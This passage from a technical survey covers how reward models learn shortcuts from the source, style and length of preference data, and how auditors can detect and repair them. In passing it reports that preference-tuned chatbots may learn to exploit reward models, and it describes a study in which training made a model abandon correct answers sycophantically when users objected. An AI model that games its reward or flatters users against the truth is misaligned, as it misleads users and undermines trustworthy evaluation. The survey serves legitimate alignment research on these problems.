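A chatbot rated 100 points below its opponent should win 1/(1 + 10^0.25), or 36% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. To get the reward model's version of this number, the researchers converted each pair of scores into a probability and averaged over the prompts. Suppose this gives the weaker chatbot 75%. The gap is 0.75 − 0.36 = 0.39. The largest gap possible would be 0.64, if the reward model gave it 100%. Dividing the actual gap by the largest possible one gives what they call the mismatch degree:

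0.39 / 0.64 = 0.61

A mismatch of 0 means the reward model agrees with the Arena on average, and 1 means it is as wrong as possible.

In their comparison of five reward models, a Skywork model from Liu and colleagues had the highest mismatch, 0.639, for Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO against GPT-4o mini. The ratings imply that the Gemma model should win 42% of the time, so a mismatch of 0.639 means the reward model gave it a win rate of about 79%. Three other reward models had mismatches between 0.51 and 0.55, and the fifth had 0.16.

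The mismatch also varied with the type of prompt. For the Skywork model, it was 0.89 on factual questions, 0.74 on coding and 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning.

Preference tuning seems to explain much of the mismatch. Without the SimPO tuning, Gemma-2-9b-it had a mismatch of only 0.155 against the same opponent. Zhu and colleagues also scored all 228 chatbots with responses in AlpacaEval and found many small, preference-optimised models near the top, often ahead of much larger commercial ones. They conclude that the bias favours a class of models with similar training methods or data. Such models may also have learned to exploit reward models, which is a question about policies.

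The Skywork model is unlikely to have learned to score responses higher just because a particular chatbot wrote them. In most of its training pairs, one Llama model wrote both responses, so preferring one chatbot over another would have done little to lower the loss. The Skywork model more likely learned to reward certain features of style, which the Gemma model happens to use heavily.

### Is the Arena a fair standard?

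The argument depends on Arena ratings accurately measuring the Gemma model's quality. Those ratings come from users' votes on their own prompts, while the reward models scored responses to AlpacaEval prompts. If the Gemma model were unusually good at AlpacaEval prompts, a high score on them would be justified.

Zhu and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval's ranking of chatbots has a 98% correlation with the Arena ranking, but that correlation is across many chatbots, and the Gemma model is an exception. AlpacaEval's AI judge gave it a win rate of 72.4%, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4o mini, even after adjusting for length. The AI judge may share the reward models' bias, as the researchers suggest, or the Gemma model's answers to these prompts may be better than its Arena rating implies. Human votes on the AlpacaEval responses would show which explanation is right.

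Arena voters have biases of their own. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI annotator to mark which response in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared these marks with the users' votes. Across 10,000 Arena conversations, the association with votes was 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity and 0.11 for factual correctness, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no association. A reward model that matched Arena votes perfectly would therefore reproduce any unjustified preference voters have for long, well-formatted answers.

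Developers can also tailor a chatbot to those tastes. In 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public release appeared on the Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts and found that the Arena version was more verbose almost every time, with a score of 0.97.

The mismatch is still useful. An Arena rating summarises the judgments of many people, so a reward model whose scores differ strongly from it deserves a closer look. But a high mismatch is evidence only that the model's scores differ from Arena users' judgments, and the auditor still has to work out which are right.

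### Correcting the scores with an offset

Zhu and colleagues also used the ratings to repair the reward models, with a method called CHARM. They took 20,000 prompts from Preference 700K, had the Gemma model and GPT-4o mini answer each one, and scored the answers with the reward model they wanted to repair. They then looked for a constant to add to all the Gemma model's scores that would make its average win rate match the one its Arena rating implied.

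If every Gemma response scored 1.32 above its rival, the Gemma model's win rate would be 79%. Lowering all its scores by 1.65 would put each response 0.33 below its rival and reduce the win rate to 42%. Real score gaps vary from prompt to prompt, so the researchers found the offset by numerical optimisation.

The response that scored higher after the offset became the chosen one, and the reward model trained for one pass on the new pairs. Unlike the adjustment Liu and colleagues made when building Skywork 80K, this offset reverses many labels, because the two responses in each pair come from different models.

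As a control, the researchers trained the reward model on the same responses with its own original labels. The table compares the results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs responses that differ subtly in content and varies their style.

| Reward model | Mismatch | Chat, own labels | Chat, adjusted labels | Overall, before retraining | Overall, own labels | Overall, adjusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
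| Skywork | 0.639 | 68.9 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 63.1 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 61.4 | 63.2 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 58.5 | 60.2 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The gains are modest and mostly in chat. The Skywork model, which had the highest mismatch, gained the most. The Mistral model did no better overall with the adjusted labels than with its own, and BTRM, which had little mismatch to correct, got slightly worse.

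The researchers repeated the repair on the Skywork model with other pairs of chatbots and got similar results. The overall score tended to improve more for pairs with greater mismatch (correlation 0.75). With Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, whose mismatch was only 0.03, the score fell by 0.1 points. This makes it less likely that extra training with adjusted labels would have helped regardless of the pair used.

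The repair also reduced the mismatch it targeted from 0.639 to 0.03 for the Skywork model, as the offset was chosen to do. But the scores of two chatbots that played no part in the repair, Qwen2 72B and Mistral Large, also moved closer to their Arena ratings. The reward model had apparently changed how it judged some features that several chatbots share.

Emojis and bold text may be among those features. Under the Skywork model's own labels, 357 of the chosen responses contained emojis, compared with 150 of the rejected ones. After the adjustment, 193 chosen and 313 rejected responses did. The chosen-to-rejected ratio for bold text also reversed, from about 1.25 to 0.87. However, these figures come from the training pairs. If the Gemma model uses more emojis than GPT-4o mini, lowering all its scores will put more emojis among the rejected responses, whether or not emojis contributed to the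 original bias. The adjustment could also teach the reward model to score responses with emojis lower, which would be a new shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the repair in practice by having the original and repaired Skywork models label pairs for DPO, then training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set. They evaluated the results on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions such as word limits. By the more lenient way of counting instructions, the Qwen model scored 72.1% before this training, 72.3% after training on the original labels and 74.5% after training on the repaired ones. By the strictest measure, which requires a response to follow every instruction in a prompt, the three scores were 56.8%, 56.2% and 57.7%. These are small differences from what seem to be single training runs.

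In the other experiment, the researchers trained the Skywork model directly on about 55,000 real Arena votes. Its mismatch fell only to 0.459, and its overall RM-Bench score dropped from 69.9 to 60.4. They explain that such data includes few votes on the chatbots that most need correcting, while a rating also draws on indirect comparisons through other chatbots. The drop in accuracy also suggests that raw votes are poor training data for telling apart subtly different responses.

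### Scores that rise with a model's style

Arena ratings exist only for whole chatbots, but a reward model might respond to a style wherever it appears. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a response fits a particular language model's writing, which doesn't require knowing who wrote the response.

They did this with the probability that a language model assigns to a text. If Qwen assigns a high probability to a response, the response resembles what Qwen would write. But some responses are predictable to every language model, such as a common phrase or a famous quotation. To remove this shared part, they subtracted the median for a panel of other language models:

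style fit for model m = (log-probability per byte under m) − (median of the same quantity under the other models)

Suppose a response has a log-probability of −0.50 per byte under Qwen, and the median for the other models is −0.60. Its style fit is the difference, 0.10, so the response is more typical of Qwen than of the others. Dividing by the number of bytes makes the values comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

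Fein and colleagues calculated the style fit of 4,800 responses to real users' prompts for ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They then measured how well it correlated with the scores of five reward models. Three were recent Skywork models, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model based on DeBERTa.

The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. The largest correlations with single language models were between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value. The square of a correlation is roughly the share of the variation in score rankings that is associated with style. That share is 1% for a typical correlation of 0.1 and about 14% for the largest, 0.37.

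The table has the correlations for five of the ten language models.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
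| DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.16 | −0.07 |

All five reward models gave higher scores to text that fits Qwen2.5 7B. The table provides little evidence that a reward model favours the style of the language model it started from. The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B had a correlation of 0.06 with Qwen3 8B's style, compared with 0.17 with Llama 3.1 8B's. The three Skywork models share a training procedure and have broadly similar preferences despite their different starting points. This suggests that the training data is the main cause, though three models are too few to establish it.

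### Why a correlation with style may reflect quality

A capable language model should predict good answers better than a weak one does. For instance, it can work out the next step of a correct solution where a weak model can't. If Qwen2.5 7B predicts a response better than the other models in the panel do, the response may therefore be one that takes some ability to predict, and a good reward model should tend to score it highly.

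Some of the results fit this explanation. Qwen2.5 0.5B is the smallest of the ten language models, and its style correlated negatively with the scores of all five reward models. The Skywork reward models gave lower scores to text that fits Llama 2, an older and weaker model, while the older DeBERTa reward model gave it higher scores. But quality doesn't explain why none of the five reward models gave notably higher scores to text that fits Gemma 3 12B, one of the largest and newest models on the panel.

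Pooling responses to different prompts is also a problem, because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts. If Qwen is relatively good at predicting code, and a reward model gives most coding answers high scores, the pooled data will show a correlation even if style never affects which of two coding answers scores higher.

A test of length by Fein and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. They had a language model write 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt. Across the five reward models, the average absolute correlation between length and score was 0.32 when they pooled all the responses, but 0.10 when they compared only responses to the same prompt. They did not report the same comparison for style, so the style correlations may also be much smaller within prompts.

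An auditor could avoid the problem by subtracting the rejected response's style fit from the chosen one's for each prompt, doing the same with the scores, and measuring the correlation between the two differences. To control for quality, the auditor could restrict the test to responses that people rated equally good, or to maths problems where both responses reach the right answer. Any remaining correlation would be much stronger evidence of a bias towards a style.

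Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the style signal is entangled with content. They consider style bias one of the harder biases to remove, unlike length bias, which they could largely correct by deleting a direction from the activations.

### Do AI judges favour model families?

If an AI judge prefers responses from its own family of models, any reward model trained on its labels will learn that preference. The evidence so far is limited. Findeis and colleagues used a Gemini model to mark traits such as enthusiasm and formatting in responses from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, so they checked whether it treated Gemini's responses differently. They found some family-specific effect, but it was too small to change their main results. However, an effect on how the model marks traits doesn't establish that it would prefer Gemini's responses.

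There is better evidence that AI labels exaggerate preferences people already have. In MultiPref, a dataset in which four people and GPT-4 Turbo labelled each pair, the association between verbosity and being chosen was 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.37 for people without relevant expertise and 0.30 to 0.32 for experts. For structured formatting, it was 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.25 to 0.26 for non-experts and 0.22 to 0.23 for experts. Training on the AI labels would therefore push a reward model slightly more towards favouring long, structured answers than training on the human labels would.

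Zhu and colleagues also asked six AI judges to choose between Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 prompts. The mismatch figures imply that DeepSeek-V3 should win about 71% of the time. A Skywork judge trained on preference data chose it only 34% of the time, a mismatch of 0.525. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model split its choices almost exactly in half, a mismatch of 0.296. The researchers count this as a bias towards the Gemma model, but a judge guessing at random would get the same result.

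Two models trained to reason before answering came closest to the expected rate. Qwen3 8B chose DeepSeek-V3 about 77% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 chose it about 79%. DeepSeek-R1's slight excess may not reflect favouritism towards its own family, because Qwen3 8B, which is from a different family, had nearly the same excess.

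## Finding out whether a cue causes the score

If a reward model gives higher scores to responses with bullet points, it may be rewarding the bullet points or something that comes with them, such as thoroughness. A correlation between the cue and the score doesn't show which. An auditor can find out only by changing the cue and keeping everything else the same.

Editing the response is the easiest test to run because it needs only a language model to make the edits. Editing the prompt takes about as much work, but it is harder to decide whether the preference should have changed. Holding out a whole source takes the most work because it means training new reward models.

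### How a correlation can mislead

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the problem with a small classifier that predicts whether a film review is positive and should ignore the review's length. They treated its output as a reward. They selected sets of reviews in which the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive, then compared the average scores of long and short reviews. The apparent effect of length grew from set to set, although the classifier never changed. When they had GPT-4o change the length of each review and compared the scores of the edited versions, the effect stayed near zero.

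They found similar gaps in several of the best reward models on RewardBench. Comparing averages gave much larger effects for length and complexity than editing responses did, and smaller effects for sentiment. One of these models, from the company NCSOFT, was designed to correct biases in another, FsfairX, including its preference for long responses. The edited responses suggest that the NCSOFT model improved less on length than the averages imply, and that it may have started to penalise complexity.

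### Rewriting a response twice

An auditor can ask a language model to change one cue and nothing else, but the model usually changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos. If the auditor compares the original response with the edited one, the difference in score includes the effect of the corrections.

Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite changes the cue and the second changes it back. They then ignore the original and compare the two rewrites:

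effect of the cue = average of [r(x, rewrite with the cue) − r(x, rewrite without it)]

GPT-4o has corrected the typos in both versions, so the corrections cancel.

They tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, a cue that should have no effect. To try to mislead the method, they added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. The table shows the scores FsfairX gave two of the reviews.

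| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wsa great to see..." | Vowel, typos: −7.6 | Consonant, no typos: −5.6 | Vowel, no typos: −5.6 |
| "My girlfriend once brought..." | Consonant: −5.2 | Vowel: −5.2 | Consonant: −5.1 |

For the first review, comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of −2.0 points for starting with a vowel. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0. For the second review, which had no added typos, the two methods give 0 and −0.1. Averaged over both reviews, the estimated effect is −1.0 with one rewrite and −0.05 with two. In the full experiment, the estimate from one rewrite likewise became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from two stayed near zero.

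The method assumes that the accidental changes are the same on average in both directions, and that they affect the score equally whether or not the cue is present. Typo corrections probably satisfy both assumptions, but changes of length may not. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may add a useful example that the short version lacks. The reward model could then score the long version higher for a good reason, and the auditor would wrongly report a length bias. Reading a sample of the rewrites is the simplest protection.

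The test can also miss shortcuts, because it covers only the cues that someone thought to edit. It works poorly when the cue is which chatbot wrote the response. Both rewrites come from the same language model, so they may have lost the original chatbot's habits. The auditor also can't simply rewrite a response to look as if another chatbot wrote it, since paraphrasing did little to stop Sun and colleagues' classifier from identifying the original chatbot. Editing is therefore best for specific cues, such as a stock phrase that the word-count classifier has flagged. It is also cheap. Reber and colleagues spent about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

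### Five cues in models trained on Skywork data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to test four reward models trained on Skywork 80K. They studied five cues:

- **Length:** more words without more substance.
- **Structure:** lists instead of prose.
- **Jargon:** technical terms that the answer doesn't need.
- **Sycophancy:** agreeing with the user and flattering them.
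- **Vagueness:** many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

For each cue, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add more of the cue, and then rewrote the result to remove it. Three people then chose between the two rewrites. On average across the cues, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs.

That average combines quite different results. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, which was their strongest preference for any cue. But people chose lists about as often, and the models disagreed with them on only 12.6% of those pairs. An auditor who measured only the models' preferences would have wrongly flagged lists as a problem.

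The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time, so the models seem to reward padding that people dislike. The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 20.9% of the time. Models that ignored jargon should choose that version about half the time, so these models may have failed to learn a penalty for jargon rather than learned to reward it.

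The human verdicts are also less reliable than they look. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate of 71.9% for length, counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3, which means only about 16% of these verdicts were unanimous. Three people flipping coins would all agree 25% of the time, although these raters could also answer "tie". The rate for vagueness was 85.7%, but three of the researchers did the judging themselves because the questions needed expertise, so the judges knew what the study was testing.

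These percentages show how often the rewrite with the cue scores higher, but not by how much. The two rewrites differ in little besides the cue, so a bonus of 0.05 could decide nearly every pair, though it would rarely matter between two answers that differ in substance. An auditor should therefore also report the average difference in score and, for comparison, the typical gap between chosen and rejected responses in real data.

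The researchers also checked 2,500 of the training pairs for the source of these preferences. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. If a reward model had no other information, the best bonus would be log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon, using the same formula as for a generator that usually wins.

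On the edited pairs, the amount of each cue had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the models may amplify subtle artifacts in the training data. This is plausible, but all four reward models were trained on the same data, so the study couldn't compare them with models whose data lacked the artifacts. Retraining on counterexamples reduced the models' preference for jargon and vagueness, which shows that training pairs can change it. The researchers also describe the labels as human preferences, although ArmoRM supplied most of them. The 65.5% may therefore reflect ArmoRM's preference for structure more than people's.

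### Adding a short prefix

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on several collections, then added "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of responses to test the effect of stating a person's identity. The prefix stands in for information about the user that might appear elsewhere in a conversation, but the test edits only the response.

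Their most detailed example is a Llama 2 model trained on SHP comments from a Reddit forum about legal advice. Unlike the reward models described so far, it read both responses at once. When the researchers gave it two copies of the same response, one with the prefix "I am a woman.", it preferred the prefixed copy 98.8% of the time.

They then added prefixes to real pairs to see how much this preference affected the model's choices. The table shows how often the model still picked the right response.

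| Prefix on the better response | Prefix on the worse response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | 79% |
| "I am a woman." | None | 88% |
| None | "I am a woman." | 61% |

The four words produced a near-total preference between otherwise identical responses, but an 18-point drop in accuracy when the responses differed. That drop is still large for such a small change, but the contrast confirms that testing otherwise identical responses shows the direction of a bias much better than its size.

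An auditor could misread the 98.8% as an effect of gender alone. A reply that opens with "I am a woman." is strange, and the model may be reacting to any extra personal sentence. Comparing two such prefixes controls for this. The model preferred "I am a woman." to "I am a man." about 90% of the time, so part of the effect depends on gender. A neutral prefix, such as "I am a person.", would be another useful control.

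The direction of the preference depended on the collection, which is the most relevant result for source shortcuts. Reward models trained on the Reddit data preferred "I am a woman." to no prefix, while those trained on HH-RLHF preferred no prefix. This held across six base models from several developers. The base models had different patterns of preferences before preference training and similar ones after training on the same collection. This is hard to explain unless the models learned the preference from the collections.

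Kumar and colleagues suggest that the result on HH-RLHF occurs because language models wrote the dataset's responses, so a human-sounding statement looks out of place there. If they are right, the prefix may work partly as a cue about the generator, by suggesting that a person wrote the response.

### Changing the prompt

To test for a shortcut that relies on what the prompt reveals about its source, the auditor keeps the two responses, y₁ and y₂, and changes the prompt from x to x′. The quantity to measure is the change in the gap between their scores:

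change in preference = [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] − [r(x′, y₁) − r(x′, y₂)]

Suppose a direct answer scores 2.0 and a warm one 1.5 under the original prompt. If they score 1.0 and 0.5 under the edited prompt, both have lost a point and the direct answer still ranks first. If they instead score 1.6 and 1.8, the warm answer ranks first. Only the second change matters for training, even though it barely moves the average score.

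In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of change in a Skywork reward model. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. The model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. If that difference were equal for all responses, it would cancel when comparing responses to the same prompt. But it was larger for responses that a language model had written for those prompts, so the prompt also changed which responses the reward model favoured.

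The same method can test whether cues to a comparison's collection or rater group affect the score. For example, an auditor could format a harmless question like the conversations in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and check whether the reward model starts to prefer a refusal. To test for rater groups, the auditor could rewrite a question in another group's spelling and dialect while keeping the request the same.

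Swapping in a different user's prompt is simpler but usually less informative, because the responses no longer answer the question. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) scored responses under their own prompts and under four random ones. For five reward models, the response's own prompt gave the highest score 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This confirms that the models take the prompt into account, but a model could pass this test and still use a source shortcut. To test for such a shortcut, the auditor needs a swapped prompt that both responses answer as well as they answered the original, such as the same question from a different user.

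Sometimes the preference should change. *RMGAP* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each prompt is written to suit one of four responses. In one example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Three Skywork models averaged only 65% to 70%, so reward models can also fail by changing their preferences too little. To account for this, Demir and colleagues labelled each pair of prompts by whether the demographic detail mattered to the answer, following rules they had developed with experts. An auditor should also decide whether a detail matters before looking at the scores.

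A reward model that reacts to any edit can also cause a false alarm. *reWordBench* reports that minor changes that preserve meaning can lower reward models' accuracy substantially, sometimes to well below chance. The auditor should therefore compare the edit's effect on the score with that of ordinary paraphrases of the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results are more reassuring, since paraphrases of the prompt accounted for only 1% to 5% of the variation in scores for seven reward models.

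Formatting mistakes can matter much more. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left out the end-of-text marker, the penalty for a wrong random prompt shrank by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four of the five main models that use one. An auditor who formats the edited conversations slightly differently could easily mistake the resulting change in score for a source effect.

### Why a random test split hides the shortcut

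Developers often test a reward model on a random share of the pooled pairs. As in the earlier example with opposite length preferences, a shortcut raises accuracy on this test because the test pairs have the same artifacts as the training pairs. Removing duplicate prompts doesn't solve this, because the artifacts come from how a team made its whole collection.

The method described earlier for generators, comparing reward models trained with and without a source, also works for whole collections. With five collections, this takes six models, one trained on all five and five that each leave out a different collection.

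Suppose a reward model scores 74% on collection C after training on the full pool, but 62% if C was left out. It may have lost a shortcut, or it may never have learned about C's subject. To check, an auditor can train another model on the other collections plus a sample of C in which the longer response wins exactly half the time. The model can then learn the subject without learning from C that length predicts the winner. If accuracy recovers to 72%, most of the drop came from the unfamiliar subject. If it stays near 62%, the length pattern in C was probably responsible. The auditor would have to balance each suspected cue this way, and any cue that nobody suspects would remain in the sample.

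The test can also miss a shortcut that works on the held-out collection. This is a real risk because collections often share an AI judge, generators or a source of prompts. The best collection to hold out is one where the cross-source table suggests the artifacts reverse.

Removing a generator's responses from the preference pairs may not remove its influence either. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models favour text from the language model they were built on, or from its family, slightly more than reward models built on other language models do. This difference remained after the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A reward model built on Llama may therefore favour Llama's responses even if its preference data contained none. Fein and colleagues found little sign of this in style correlations, so the effect may be small or may vary with the models tested. Training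 data also mattered, since models trained on preference data from the Tülu project favoured Tülu's responses more than models trained on Skywork data did.

### Benchmarks as held-out sources

Parts of a public benchmark may already be in the training data, so it may not work as a held-out source. After Liu and colleagues released Skywork 80K, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of its prompts might overlap with the benchmark. These came from a Magpie set generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and reproduced them.

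A script that looks for shared runs of words found 5,402 matching prompts in the training set. Liu and colleagues removed the matching pairs from the Magpie set, which left 445 matching prompts in the whole training set, and retrained their two reward models. The smaller model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one's from 93.8 to 94.3, even though overlap would normally inflate a score. However, the smaller model lost 1.1 points on ordinary chat, and the larger one lost 1.5 on difficult chat.

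Perhaps the overlap didn't help because the training set contained the benchmark's prompts with Llama's responses and ArmoRM's labels, so it didn't show which of the benchmark's own responses was correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs reflected preferences that conflicted with the benchmark's. The changes are also small enough that differences between training runs could explain them.

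Besides the overlap in Skywork, the same script found 15,349 matching prompts in Preference 700K. A benchmark with only new prompts would prevent this overlap, but its chosen responses could still come disproportionately from leading chatbots, as they do in *Long-form RewardBench*.

Further filtering raised the larger model's score to 96.8, but Liu and colleagues didn't release that version, partly because they couldn't tell whether it had improved or had overfitted to RewardBench.

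### When the test data cause the failure

A reward model can also do badly on a new collection because of what the labels there measure. ArmoRM computes 19 separate scores, with names such as "helpfulness" and "verbosity", before combining them. In a forum report, one researcher tested how well each score predicted which response people preferred. By the researcher's criteria, which included at least 65% accuracy, 17 of the 19 scores passed on RewardBench and 18 on HelpSteer2, but only one passed on HH-RLHF.

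The failures on HH-RLHF are hard to interpret. The verbosity score was higher for the preferred response in only 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs, but on 200 HelpSteer2 pairs selected to differ mainly in verbosity, it was higher for the more verbose response 95% of the time. So the score apparently measures verbosity well, and the chosen responses in the HH-RLHF sample tended to be less verbose. The sample also mixed the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of the collection, so a helpfulness score could be higher for the rejected response whenever raters had preferred a refusal.

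The success on HelpSteer2 also calls for some caution. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list the original HelpSteer among ArmoRM's training data and found no statement of whether ArmoRM was also trained on HelpSteer2. Even if it wasn't, HelpSteer2 is a much less demanding test than a dataset from an unrelated team, because it is the successor to HelpSteer and uses similar rating scales.

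## Repairing the comparisons

A developer who finds that a reward model relies on where comparisons came from can collect different pairs, add artificial ones, or reweight the existing ones. No single repair addresses every way a source can reveal the preferred response.

### Drawing both responses from one generator

If one model writes both responses in every pair, any bonus for the generator is the same for both and cancels. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested this with DPO on six language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the same 10,000 safety prompts and varied where the responses came from. They sent each trained model 100 harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o gave the reply the worst harmfulness score. The table averages their results over the six models.

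| Chosen response | Rejected response | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The trained model's own | 54% |
| Original dataset's, labelled by people | Original dataset's, labelled by people | 26% |
| Best from 11 models, by a reward model | Worst from the same 11 | 22% |
| Best of the trained model's own, by a reward model | Worst of its own | 14% |

With the GPT-4o pairs, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. We'd expect both if the models were learning to recognise GPT-4o's style. But nobody checked that GPT-4o's response was the safer one in each pair, and any pairs where it wasn't could also explain some of the harm. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because a reward model picked the winners in both. The gap between them is only 8 points on average, and at most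 3 points for three of the six models.

When different models write the chosen and rejected responses, training on the comparisons can also pass on traits that no single pair displays. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They studied training data for OLMo 3, an open model, in which a large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a tiny one wrote every rejected response. The large model abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as the tiny one.

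The wider dataset has almost no conversations in which a user corrects the chatbot, and none in which the chatbot wrongly gives in. Even so, DPO on the Qwen pairs raised the OLMo model's rate of giving in from 12% to 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect, so developers can't count on fixing such a problem by removing suspect examples.

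Both studies trained policies directly on the pairs. A reward model fitted to the same pairs would have the same incentive, but neither study tested one.

The main drawback of using one generator is that the differences become subtler and the labels noisier. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes using several responses from one strong model as deliberately difficult training pairs. It also compares two ways of labelling on a benchmark category where the responses are hard to tell apart. A reward model was right 87% of the time and a language model acting as judge 54%, so labels from that judge would have been little better than chance. Wang and colleagues likewise found that safety was best when a linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses moderately well, and got worse when it could hardly separate them.

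Using one generator also leaves a reward model other ways to learn where a comparison came from. Raters can still prefer longer responses in one collection and shorter ones in another, and the prompts they write can still reveal which group they belong to. Assigning prompts to raters at random would stop prompts from revealing the group, but people would then judge answers to questions they didn't ask and may not understand.

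### Balancing the generators in existing data

A developer can select pairs from existing data so that each generator wins as often as it loses against every other generator. Giving any generator's answers a bonus then doesn't help the reward model predict which answer won.

Balancing concentrates labelling errors. Suppose a strong model gives the better answer in 9,000 of 10,000 pairs against a weak one, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The weak model is then labelled the winner in 1,800 pairs, but it gave the better answer in only 900 of them. Keeping those 1,800 pairs and a random 1,800 of the strong model's labelled wins gives a balanced set in which about 26% of the labels are wrong. The weak model's labelled wins are therefore worth rechecking before they make up half the set.

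Balancing is impossible when one side always wins, as the experts did in most of the pairs that Sencar and colleagues collected. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) had the same problem in *Style-Debiased DPO*, where they trained a language model to recall facts. Each pair had a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. About two-thirds of those attempts were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style.

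They used a language model to find these style-only pairs, then swapped their labels. If a share p of the pairs has a real factual difference, each swapped pair gets the weight p/(1 − p). With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3, so the push towards the reference style is 2 × 1 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. The model still learns the facts from the two factual pairs. Ordinary DPO with the same reference answers didn't improve accuracy, but the corrected version did. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair.

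### Pairing responses with the wrong prompts

*RRM*, short for "robust reward model" (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), proposed a repair that doesn't require knowing which cues matter. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, in which the prompt and the responses together determine how well each response meets the request, while the responses alone determine artifacts such as length and bold text. Both could affect the label, but the goal is a reward model that responds only to how well each response meets the request.

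Ordinary pairs may not contain enough information to achieve this, because both responses nearly always address the prompt. If the better response is also always the longer one, nothing in the data shows which property mattered. The method therefore adds responses that don't answer the prompt:

1. For each original pair, draw two other pairs at random. Their four responses answer other prompts.
2. Under the original prompt, match each of its own two responses against each of the four borrowed ones. Label the prompt's own response as chosen, even if it lost its original comparison. This gives eight new pairs.
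3. Match the four borrowed responses against each other under the same prompt, and label these six pairs as ties.
4. Train an ordinary reward model and run it on a random half of the new pairs. Keep the pairs where its predicted probability is off by at least 0.2, and train a new reward model on these and the original data.

Suppose the prompt asks how to descale a kettle, and one borrowed response explains a tax form under bold headings. The plain kettle answer wins, so a model that rewards bold text makes a mistake. Before the filtering in step 4, each response wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts, so any cue it contains appears exactly as often among winners as among losers. In the ties, the loss is lowest when the model scores both responses equally, so a bonus for bold text also raises the loss there.

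A reward model could still exploit the artifact in the original pairs while getting all the new pairs right. It could check whether each response fits the prompt, and use bold text only to choose between two that do. The paper's formal argument doesn't rule this out, so the case for the method rests on the paper's experiments.

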